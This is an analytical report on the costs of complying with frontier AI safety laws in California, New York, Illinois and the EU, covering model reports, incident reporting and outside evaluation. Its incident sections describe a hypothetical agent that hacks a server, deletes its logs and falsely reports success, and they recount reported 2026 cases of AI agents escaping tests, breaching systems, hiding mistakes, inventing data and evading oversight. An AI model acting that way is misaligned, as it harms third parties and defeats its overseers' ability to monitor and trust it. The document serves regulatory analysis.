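Researchers can copy many of the results from the system card. The justification is harder to write because someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and executives have to approve the justification. If the new material takes 150 hours, it costs $22,500 at the assumed rate of $150 an hour.

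A developer can get 15 more business days to submit the report if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. But it must immediately send an interim version that includes the justification, so the extension helps mainly with the appendices.

For its most capable models, a developer must also update the Model Report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, poses no more risk than a model already judged safe or will have a more capable successor within a month. Frequent releases should make these scheduled updates rare. Anthropic, for example, replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in less than four months. Other updates could be more common, because a significant change to a model's capabilities, its tools or the way people use it can require one. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the risk assessment and the update before releasing the change,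 which may delay a product team that wants to give a model access to new tools.

### Using one document for several laws

The overlap among the state laws saves a lot of work. Latham & Watkins expects existing compliance programs to need "only modest adjustments" for Illinois's framework, transparency and incident-reporting rules. The EU code requires more:

| Document | Where it can serve | What needs separate work |
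|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All three states | EU: measurable risk tiers, forecasts, more types of risk and an unredacted copy |
| System card | All three states, as the transparency report | Illinois: machine-readable summaries. EU: the rest of the Model Report |
| Summary of risk from internal use | All three states | EU: a description of internal use in the Model Report |
| EU Model Report | EU only | A public summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk |

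Crowell & Moring note that Illinois accepts a system card too. But a 300-page PDF may not count as machine-readable, so an engineer might also have to produce a structured file, which should be cheap once the company has a template.

The difference between "catastrophic" and "systemic" risk is harder to deal with. The state definition of catastrophic risk covers three kinds of incidents and sets a minimum level of harm. The EU code always requires developers to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation (using AI to distort the beliefs or behavior of large groups or powerful people). They must then look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A framework written only for California could leave out manipulation.

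The EU framework must also include, for each risk with defined tiers, the developer's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. A company may be willing to share this forecast with a regulator but not with its competitors.

The state laws let developers redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Developers must send the EU framework to the AI Office without redactions, and can redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it. Staff therefore have to maintain a full text and a public text, and apply any correction to both.

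A combined framework can also create legal risk. If a company publishes a single document to cover every jurisdiction, a state attorney general might try to enforce promises made only to satisfy the EU. For that reason, lawyers may prefer two narrower documents, even though they cost more to maintain.

The summaries of risk from internal use are easier to share. A developer could write four a year and send each to three state agencies. It might write fewer, since California lets it set another reasonable schedule by writing to the Office of Emergency Services. In New York, the state must approve a different schedule, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recommends that companies consider asking for one. If each summary costs $14,000, as in the earlier example, writing two a year instead of four would save $28,000.

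### How much of the work the laws added

The main argument that these laws are cheap is that the companies were already writing the documents. SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025. By then, five large developers had the following frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025):

| Company | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | April 15, 2025 |
| Anthropic | 2.2 | May 14, 2025 |
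| Meta | 1.1 | July 14, 2025 |
| xAI | Not numbered | August 20, 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 | September 22, 2025 |

The version numbers show that at least four of the companies were revising their frameworks before California required it. The EU's duties began in August 2025, so they may have influenced the last two entries, although Google's was already its third version. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in a draft of the code with what leading companies had published and collected the passages relevant to each measure.

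Supporters of SB 53 made the same argument. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill "very light-touch", and Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* concludes that much of the law codifies practices the major companies already claim to follow. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before the governor signed it.

Companies had different starting points, and the laws will add more writing for a developer with a thin framework than for Anthropic. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) found that the industry had not yet settled on norms for transparency. The EU code is also more specific than the voluntary frameworks. For example, it requires companies to define risk thresholds in advance (Soder and Prović).

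For companies that already had good documents, the laws added new obligations more than new writing. A developer must now follow its own framework, publish its reports by fixed deadlines, and avoid making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that Anthropic welcomed the change because companies could no longer quietly abandon their transparency commitments.

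A binding document costs more to write than the voluntary ones developers already publish. A researcher can post a voluntary report after a colleague has checked it, but if a wrong sentence could lead to a penalty of $1 million, lawyers will want to read it first. The ban on false statements also covers anything a developer says about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk, so blog posts and interviews may need review too.

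Anthropic's experience gives this reply some support. The company supported SB 53 and already had its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the frameworks in the table, but it still published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law. It did so on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) identifies Anthropic as the first major AI company to publish such a plan. Much of the content may have come from existing policies, but the company now has to keep two frameworks consistent.

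But only so much legal review is worth paying for. SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, which should cover most honest mistakes. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. If a review lowers the chance of a $1 million fine from 3% to 1%, it saves $20,000 on average, enough for 20 hours of outside counsel at the assumed rate. A company that also worries about its reputation would pay for more.

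If a lawyer reads 10 pages an hour, a full review of twelve 200-page cards would take 240 hours and cost $240,000 at outside rates. The state ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies only to frontier models, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has written that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If only four cards covered frontier models and lawyers read only the 80 pages on catastrophic risk in each, the review would take 32 hours and cost $32,000.

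The same approach works for the framework. If the company would have spent 200 of the 330 first-year hours on its voluntary policy anyway, the law adds 130 hours, or $19,500, plus $20,000 for outside counsel. Legal review accounts for most of this added cost but only a small part of the total work. The EU code probably adds more writing than all three state laws together, because it requires confidential security details and plans for future development, which system cards do not normally contain.

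A company could decline to sign the code and prove another way that it complies with the AI Act, but that would probably cost more. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

### Late reports, errors and vague promises

Voluntary reporting was unreliable. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 about three weeks before it published a model card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the following month without a system card. The Future of Life Institute's comparison covered eight companies but listed no framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. California can now fine a large developer that releases a frontier model without the required report, so the developer must have the document ready by release day.

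Tight deadlines can also lead to mistakes. One day after releasing the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that came from a different model and corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside evaluator. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, it fixed the model's name on figures in three sections and corrected which setting it had reported as the model's best on one test. It also corrected a detail in the Opus 4.8 card within a week. None of these errors appears to involve a misleading claim about catastrophic risk, but they are a reason to budget time for a final check and some hours for corrections after release.

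Longer documents are not always more useful. The LessWrong reviewer of the Fable 5 card skipped parts because of its length and glossed over sections that had changed little since earlier cards. If regulators do the same, some of the money spent on writing is wasted. Developers could add a summary of what changed since the last model, which would cost little and could save readers many hours.

The laws may also encourage companies to promise less. It is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate" testing than a promise to run a specific test by a specific date. California's law only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a vague framework might comply and would need less legal review. Brookings similarly warns that transparency reports could become boilerplate. The EU code leaves less room for vagueness because companies must set measurable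 risk tiers and justify them, but this also makes the framework more expensive to write.

Writing safety documents can also delay other safety work, because the people who can explain a dangerous-capability test are often the ones who design the next one. Compliance budgets do not include this delay, and no company appears to have measured it. It could matter more than the salary cost, which is €21,200 for 100 hours of a research scientist's writing at The Future Society's rate of €212 an hour. Policy staff can reduce the delay by drafting from test records and asking researchers only to correct the text, which moves some of the hours to people who cost about half as much.

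## Reporting safety incidents

Developers choose when to release a model and can schedule the paperwork around that date. Incidents can happen at any time, so much of the cost of reporting them comes from keeping people available.

### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
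- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk (tests designed to provoke this behavior don't count)

The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) uses the same definition, and Crowell & Moring list the same four kinds of event for Illinois.

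The first three require actual harm. If a thief copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably not have to report it. A California Assembly committee analysis says the state's bill was narrowed to require actual harm in some categories, among other changes that addressed opponents' concerns. New York's earlier text, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, covered the theft or escape of model weights and the critical failure of technical controls if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm.

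The EU code covers much more, including cyberattacks, harm to a single person's mental health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It expressly counts the theft of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. But Latham & Watkins note that the code leaves the criteria for reporting a serious incident unclear.

### The deadlines

The table draws on SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* and the EU code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

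| Law and type of incident | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovering the incident |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it did |
| Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours | Learning enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred |
| All three states: imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | Discovering the danger |
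| EU: serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| EU: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU: death | 10 days | Same |
| EU: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Same |

The follow-up duties differ more than the deadlines. In the three states, a developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report, so one filing can be enough. Under the EU code, it must update its report on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The EU deadlines come from the code, while the AI Act's recital 115, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for reports "without undue delay" and gives no number of days.

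California's 15-day deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, but the company might investigate for weeks before concluding that it has discovered one. In New York and Illinois, the deadline starts once the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. New York's governor had proposed following California, with a 15-day deadline and reports only of confirmed incidents, but legislators won a shorter deadline and a lower standard of proof, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

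### One incident from detection to final report

Suppose that in 2027 an AI agent doing routine coding work inside a large developer breaks into another company's server. It deletes the log of what it did and reports that it finished the task normally. The agent runs on a frontier model also sold in the EU.

An automated monitor raises an alert at 8 p.m. on a Friday. The on-call security engineer shuts the agent down, saves the remaining records and calls the incident manager. Safety researchers work through the night, and by 10 a.m. on Saturday they know that the agent's report was false.

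An in-house lawyer then has to classify the event. Nobody was hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion, so deception is the only category left. The exception for tests doesn't apply because the agent was doing ordinary work. Deciding whether the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk is harder, and the lawyer needs a researcher's help to do it.

If they decide that it probably does, the reports to New York and Illinois are due by 10 a.m. on Tuesday. None of the reporting sections makes an exception for weekends. The European deadline probably counts from Friday night, when the engineer saw that the model was involved, so the first report to the AI Office is due by Wednesday. California's report isn't due for another week and a half, but the company would probably send it with the others because the content is the same.

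The state reports are short. On California's form, developers give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe what happened in a "short and plain statement", and say whether it involved internal use of the model. All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests, so lawyers don't have to write them with competitors or journalists in mind.

The first EU report also covers the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The final report adds a root-cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident, and any related patterns, such as data on near misses. If the company resolves the incident ten weeks after its first report, it must send two updates in between.

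The hours below are assumed:

| Stage | Staff | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and escalation | On-call engineer, incident manager | 4 |
| Containment and triage | Security engineers, safety researchers | 60 |
| Legal classification | In-house lawyers, a safety researcher | 16 |
| First state report | Lawyer, policy staff, an executive | 8 |
| Reports to the other two states | Policy staff, lawyer | 4 |
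| First EU report | Policy staff, lawyer, researcher | 12 |
| Two EU updates | Policy staff, lawyer, researcher | 16 |
| Final EU report | Researchers, lawyers, an executive | 40 |
| Total | | 160 |

The first two stages are substantive work that any responsible company would do even if no law required it. The other 96 hours are administrative and cost $14,400 at $150 an hour. Ten hours of outside counsel at $1,000 an hour would bring the total to $24,400. The EU reports take 68 of the 96 hours, mostly because of the root-cause analysis, some of which a company would want for its own use.

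Federal law could eventually remove some of the duplication. Each state can accept reports made under an equivalent federal standard, but New York would still require a copy, and Illinois would accept only a standard that also required independent audits.

### Why short deadlines mainly raise fixed costs

A 15-day deadline includes about ten working days, so ordinary staff can classify an incident and write the report during office hours. A 72-hour deadline that starts on a Friday evening includes one working day, or none on a holiday weekend. The shorter deadline doesn't make the report longer, but it requires someone who can judge the model's behavior and someone who can approve a legal filing to be reachable every day of the year, even if no incident occurs.

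The next example assumes that a company pays one lawyer and one researcher $1,500 a week each to be on call. It also assumes that the company runs eight-hour training drills for ten people, once a year under the longer deadline and twice a year under the shorter one. One employee spends a quarter of their time monitoring outside sources, because the EU code requires companies to check media and police reports, social media, research papers and incident databases.

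| Assumed cost | If every deadline were 15 days | With 72-hour deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| On-call lawyer and researcher | $0 | $156,000 a year |
| Training drills | $12,000 a year | $24,000 a year |
| Monitoring outside sources | $75,000 a year | $75,000 a year |
| Total fixed cost | $87,000 a year | $255,000 a year |
| Cost of each report | $22,900 | $24,400 |

The shorter deadline nearly triples the fixed cost but raises the cost of each report by only 7%, which covers ten extra hours of weekend work. A year with no incidents would still cost $255,000, and a year with three would cost $328,200.

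The laws may be responsible for only a small part of the fixed cost. Large developers already have security engineers on call, and the EU's data protection law gives companies 72 hours to report many breaches of personal data, so some lawyers are on call too. California's 24-hour rule has also applied since January 2026, and a company can't obey it unless someone can recognize an imminent danger at any hour. Crowell & Moring advise developers to design their whole incident response around that limit. A company with a good security team would probably mainly need to add a rota of safety researchers.

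### A comparison from cybersecurity

The closest official cost estimate is for the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a 2022 US law for sectors such as energy, water and health care. The law also sets a 72-hour deadline, which starts when an organization reasonably believes an incident has occurred. In its 2024 proposed rule, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) estimated that about 316,000 organizations would file about 210,500 reports over 11 years, at a cost to industry of $1.4 billion.

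The cost averages about $6,650 per report, but that figure overstates the cost of filing one. CISA expected organizations to spend the most on learning what the rule required, then on preserving records, and then on reporting. The estimate works out to one report per organization every 16 or 17 years, so most of the organizations would seldom file anything.

The comparison fits the state reports best. In the example above, classifying the incident and filing in three states takes 28 hours and costs $4,200 before outside counsel, which is in the same range. The comparison is a weaker guide to the EU reports, because explaining why a model behaved as it did is harder than describing a ransomware attack and needs more expensive people. Frontier developers also have to work out whether a new kind of event qualifies at all, while a company hit by ransomware knows it has been attacked.

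### What happened in 2026

The best-known incidents of 2026 became public mainly through the companies' own announcements. After OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, the company asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). SB 53 did not cover the hack, an omission that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

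Lowering the law's computing threshold might not have closed that gap. The hack still would not have met the definition unless someone had been hurt, the damage had reached $1 billion or the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk.

In September OpenAI published six more cases and introduced a process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). According to *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News), the cases occurred during training or evaluation and included attempts to hide mistakes, invent data and act without permission. These were the first reports under a new disclosure framework, which also covers attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems.

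By October 16 the total had reached 19, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had labeled two of the newest cases "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. OpenAI's label doesn't make them critical safety incidents under state law.

In another case, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government was not told until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

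A shorter deadline might not have revealed these cases sooner. Every deadline in the table is counted from when the developer discovers or suspects an incident, so a company that finds a June incident in August can still file on time. Spending on logs and monitoring would probably speed up reporting more than cutting the deadline from 15 days to three. State reports also go to state agencies, which don't have to pass them to a victim in another country.

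Nobody outside the state government seems to know how many reports California has received. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first annual summary by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary will contain only anonymized and aggregated information. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

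### What handling the reports costs the state

California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the 2025–26 fiscal year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and outside consultants, according to a California Senate floor analysis. Their work would include setting up the reporting system, reviewing incident reports, investigating, publishing summaries and enforcing the law.

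That estimate seems to describe an earlier version of the bill that had developers report to the attorney general. Under the final law, they report to the Office of Emergency Services, and the analysis contains no figure for that office. The $2 million is therefore best read as the cost of the whole program, including incident reports.

The state also has a large fixed cost. If it spent a quarter of the $2 million on handling incident reports and received five in a year, each would cost $100,000. With 50 reports, the cost would fall to $10,000 each, provided the same staff could read them all.

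### How much should developers have to report?

Opponents of broad definitions worry that agencies will receive many reports of little use. The risk is real because filing costs much less than a fine. In the example, the three state reports cost $1,800 once the lawyers have classified the incident. With a maximum penalty of $1 million, a large developer would save money on average by reporting any borderline event that had more than a 0.18% chance of leading to the full fine if unreported. Members of the public can also report incidents, and Gluck notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that developers may worry about unverified claims.

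A broad definition of a safety incident also makes companies examine more events that turn out not to count. If staff spent half an hour on each of 1,000 alerts a year, the screening would take 500 hours and cost $75,000, even if the company filed no reports.

The argument for a broader definition is that regulators learn little if they hear only about disasters. They could still act on a stolen model that has not yet hurt anyone, for example. The argument has become stronger since the Hugging Face hack, and the cost to developers is a weak reason to reject a broader definition. Classifying all 19 of OpenAI's published cases and filing them with the three states would have cost about $80,000 at the assumed rates. The added cost would have been even lower because the company had already investigated and written up those cases voluntarily.

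The burden on regulators is a better reason for caution, because a small office could miss a serious report among hundreds of minor ones. The EU code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. It partly solves the problem by letting companies report near misses as combined data in the final report on a related incident. States could ask for similar totals in the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, which would add a few hours of work to a document that large developers already have to write.

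## Outside evaluation under the EU code

A developer's own staff can do almost all the work described so far, but the EU code also requires signatories to let independent outsiders test many of their models. This external evaluation examines the model itself, while a compliance audit checks whether the company followed its framework and the law.

### When a developer needs outside evaluators

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires developers to run their own tests for each systemic risk and also have qualified independent evaluators test the model for it. Every signatory must assess at least the four risks that the code names, so a new flagship model normally needs outside testing for at least those four. One evaluator can cover several risks if it has the expertise.

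A developer can skip the outside test for a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. That requires three things:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, ignoring differences too small to raise the risk materially.
- Nothing else the developer knows about the model's design, behavior or safeguards points to a material increase in risk.

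The reference model must either have reached the market before the code was published in July 2025 or have passed a full risk assessment, with a Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well enough to compare the two models, which the code presumes if the developer built both. If the reference model later loses that status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

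This exception most helps companies that release models often. A small, cheap model will usually score below the company's flagship and qualify, while a new flagship usually won't. Anthropic's finding that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 might not be enough on its own for Opus 5 to qualify, because the comparison under the code covers each relevant benchmark.

A developer can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early, promptly notified the candidates it identified and still failed to appoint a qualified one. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

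A developer must include any available reports from its outside evaluators in the Model Report and explain why it chose those evaluators, or justify having none.

### Who qualifies, and what they must receive

An independent evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in its management, and the developer must not control its conclusions. It also needs significant expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, suitable information security and, if it will see commercial secrets, a confidentiality agreement. The code doesn't forbid fees, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would probably not count as financially independent.

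The developer must give evaluators adequate:

- **access to the model**, including, where appropriate, its internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards
- **information**, such as the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results
- **time** to design, debug, run and analyze the tests
- **resources**, including computing budgets and engineering support

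The code gives at least 20 business days as an example, rather than a fixed minimum, of the time appropriate for most risks and methods. This includes time to design the tests as well as run them.

These terms require deep access to the model but not to the rest of the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that most outside evaluators have never worked inside a developer's live internal systems, which makes it hard for them to judge whether the company's internal safeguards are sufficient. Access to those systems would cost more to arrange.

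The duty continues after release. Unless the model counts as similarly safe, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The developer must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, and it normally can't hold back their findings for more than 30 business days.

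### Outside security reviews

The rule on security reviews is weaker. A developer needs regular independent reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and only as appropriate to the risk. It can replace them with another measure that achieves the same objective if it justifies the substitute in the Model Report. The code sets no minimum time or access for the reviewers, and the only qualification it requires is independence. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

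A large developer with a strong security team could therefore argue that it needs no outside review. The code requires security measures that protect against outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A review that fully imitated such an attack could cost roughly that much, although most reviews would be far smaller.

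### Who has signed

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 28 signatories in April 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on outside evaluation. Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba were not on the list. Many of the signatories are small companies, and the Commission says the chapter matters only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

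Providers that don't sign the code can use other appropriate methods to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They still have to assess and reduce systemic risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. They don't have to follow the code's 20-day search or its test for similarly safe models, but they have to persuade the AI Office that their own approach is adequate, and the office will probably compare it with the code. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

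### What the developer pays for

The table shows the estimated cost of outside evaluation for one flagship model, with a separate evaluator for each of four risks. The experts' daily rate comes from The Future Society's estimate. All other inputs are assumptions, including rates of $150 an hour for staff and $1,000 an hour for outside counsel.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' fees, if any | Two experts per risk for 20 days at $3,000 a day | $480,000 |
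| Computing credits | $50,000 per risk | $200,000 |
| Engineers who support the evaluators | 160 hours per risk | $96,000 |
| Secure access | 200 hours of security engineering | $30,000 |
| Choosing evaluators and agreeing contracts | 30 staff hours and 5 hours of outside counsel per risk | $38,000 |
| Reviewing findings for the Model Report | 60 hours | $9,000 |
| Total | | $853,000 |

This is roughly double The Future Society's figure of €410,201 for the largest models, which covered one evaluation and a likely repeat rather than four separate evaluations. Most of the money pays for testing. Only the last two items, $47,000 in all, are clearly administrative.

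The evaluators and outside lawyers would invoice $500,000, and the rest of the total would be part of the developer's salary and computing budgets. If the evaluators took no payment, the invoices would fall to $20,000, but the developer would still spend $373,000. The credits are valued at what a customer would pay, so they cost the developer less than $200,000 unless it is short of computing capacity.

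The exception for similarly safe models substantially lowers the yearly cost. A developer with six releases would spend $1.7 million if two needed outside evaluation and $5.1 million if all six did.

Waiting time could cost more than everything in the table. If evaluators start on a nearly finished version while the company runs its own tests, the 20 business days may not delay the release. If they can start only when the model is final, the release slips by four weeks. For a model expected to earn an extra $10 million a week in profit, that delay would cost $40 million.

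Some of this spending would happen without the code. OpenAI promises in its framework to work with outside evaluators if it decides a release warrants deeper testing and if such testing is "available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored that framework at 25% for third-party replication of its tests, because so much is left to the company's discretion. The code therefore adds to OpenAI's costs mostly through releases that the company would otherwise have chosen not to send out for testing.

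### Who pays the evaluators

Developers don't always pay for the evaluators' work. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It takes no funding from AI companies, though it accepts large amounts of free computing from developers. Most of its income comes from donations by foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and a small part comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office.

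The fee in the table would therefore be zero for a METR assessment, and donors and taxpayers would cover the evaluators' salaries. A budget that counts only the developer's spending would understate the evaluation's cost.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* provides the most systematic evidence on this funding. The 2026 study traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it found, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 external ones, or roughly two per card. The same few outside organizations appear in the cards of several developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports most of this work, and this concentration is significantly greater than chance would produce.

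The 68% is a share of evaluations rather than spending. A quick automated benchmark counts as much as months of expert testing, so the outside share of the cost could be much higher or lower than a third. The study also covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Its figure of two outside evaluations per card still suggests that outside testing on every major risk would be new for many releases, since the code always covers four risks.

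Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund instead. A shared fund would make evaluators less dependent on any single developer for income and would move the cost from donors to the companies.

### Evaluators' budgets as a check

An organization's total budget is a rough ceiling on the cost of its evaluations. In late 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated yearly budgets of $5 million for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research, another nonprofit evaluator. It estimated that replicating their work in-house would cost a lab $25 million, assuming the lab paid higher salaries.

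The METR figure now looks low. METR lists 27 technical and six operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy staff. At an assumed $300,000 each for pay, benefits and overheads, those 33 people alone would cost $9.9 million a year. If Apollo's budget were still $15 million, the two together would cost about $25 million, before any adjustment for the higher salaries at a lab.

The post compared its $25 million figure for testing with a training cost of $25 billion to $75 billion for GPT-6, and concluded that testing might add 0.1% to the total. People who had worked at AI labs told the author that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested 1% instead. That would be $250 million on a $25 billion training run.

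As with The Future Society's estimate, the dollar amounts are more useful than the percentages. The $25 million would pay for a year of testing, possibly of several models, while the training cost is for one model. The training cost is also a guess, and Anthropic has since said that outsiders generally overestimate how much computing its models need. If a training run cost $1 billion, $25 million would be 2.5% of it.

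Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* objected that outside checks also slow down the teams around them, which it called "coordination friction". The original post's author replied there that the tenfold increase already covered this. Both sides therefore agree that the evaluators' bill is not the largest cost, but they disagree about how large that cost is. The only evidence for the factor of ten is the opinion of unnamed lab employees.

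### What governments pay for evaluations

Public contracts are the best source of real prices, because governments publish them. The UK contracts in the table come from two notices by the UK's science and technology ministry, DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) and DSIT (2025), and from the procurement sites Find a Tender and Contracts Finder. Contracts Finder (2024) is the source for the red-teaming, and Contracts Finder (2025) is the source for the fund.

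| Service | Contract value |
|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming, February to May 2024 | £160,750 |
| Running a fund to buy outside evaluations, October 2024 to March 2025 | £2.3 million |
| Research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities, from July 2025 | £2.5 million at first, £5 million in total |
| Review of AISI's risk-assessment methods, October 2025 | £63,543 |
| Participants and a platform for 40 to 60 studies with people | £5 million |

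Some tests are expensive because they need many participants, as the last contract shows. About 20 of its studies measure "uplift", meaning how much a model helps people with a task, and each needs an average of 200 participants for about four hours. Across all the studies, the £5 million averages £83,000 to £125,000 per study. That covers recruiting and paying participants, but not the researchers who design the studies and analyze the results.

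The AI Office also buys evaluation services to check models itself. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the office's 2025 tender at €9.08 million. The July notice, copied in licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), raised it to €9.33 million. The tender had six lots, five for particular risks and one for software to test AI agents. According to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* notice, contractors on the five risk lots would run workshops, build private tests, brief the office on new developments and carry out red-teaming and uplift studies on demand.

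*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announced that a group of six organizations had won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for three years. If all six lots last that long, the average lot is worth about €500,000 a year. That would pay for little more than one research scientist at the salary The Future Society gives for a frontier developer, so the contractors must either pay much less or find other funding.

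At least some of the evaluators have donor funding. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization, for manipulation tests it was developing for the AI Office. Another $200,000 went to Apart Research for similar work. The tender prices therefore understate the cost of the evaluations, as a developer's invoices do.

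### The shortage of evaluators

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) described the field as a few specialized private groups, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. Many of them focus on particular risks. Some of the private groups also work for governments. SecureBio, for example, belongs to the group that won the EU contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and SecureBio (2026) mentions an earlier award from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

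The expected number of evaluations doesn't by itself imply a severe shortage of evaluators. If 10 to 15 companies each release two models a year that need outside evaluation on four risks, that makes 80 to 120 evaluations a year. If each takes one team 20 business days, seven to eleven teams could do them all. METR's technical staff could fill several of those teams.

But evaluators specialize. METR, for example, studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, and its staff can't simply switch to testing whether models could help someone make biological weapons. Two developers that plan to release models in the same month may want the same biology experts. An evaluator also needs time for its own research, because it may learn little about this year's models from a test that was difficult for last year's.

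UK contracts show that specialized work can attract far fewer bidders than general work. The cyber and autonomy contract attracted 18 bids, while the review of AISI's risk methods attracted one, from the nonprofit SaferAI. The ministry skipped a competition for the review because of an "absence of competition for technical reasons". A developer might likewise get many replies to a public call but find no one qualified to evaluate a particular risk.

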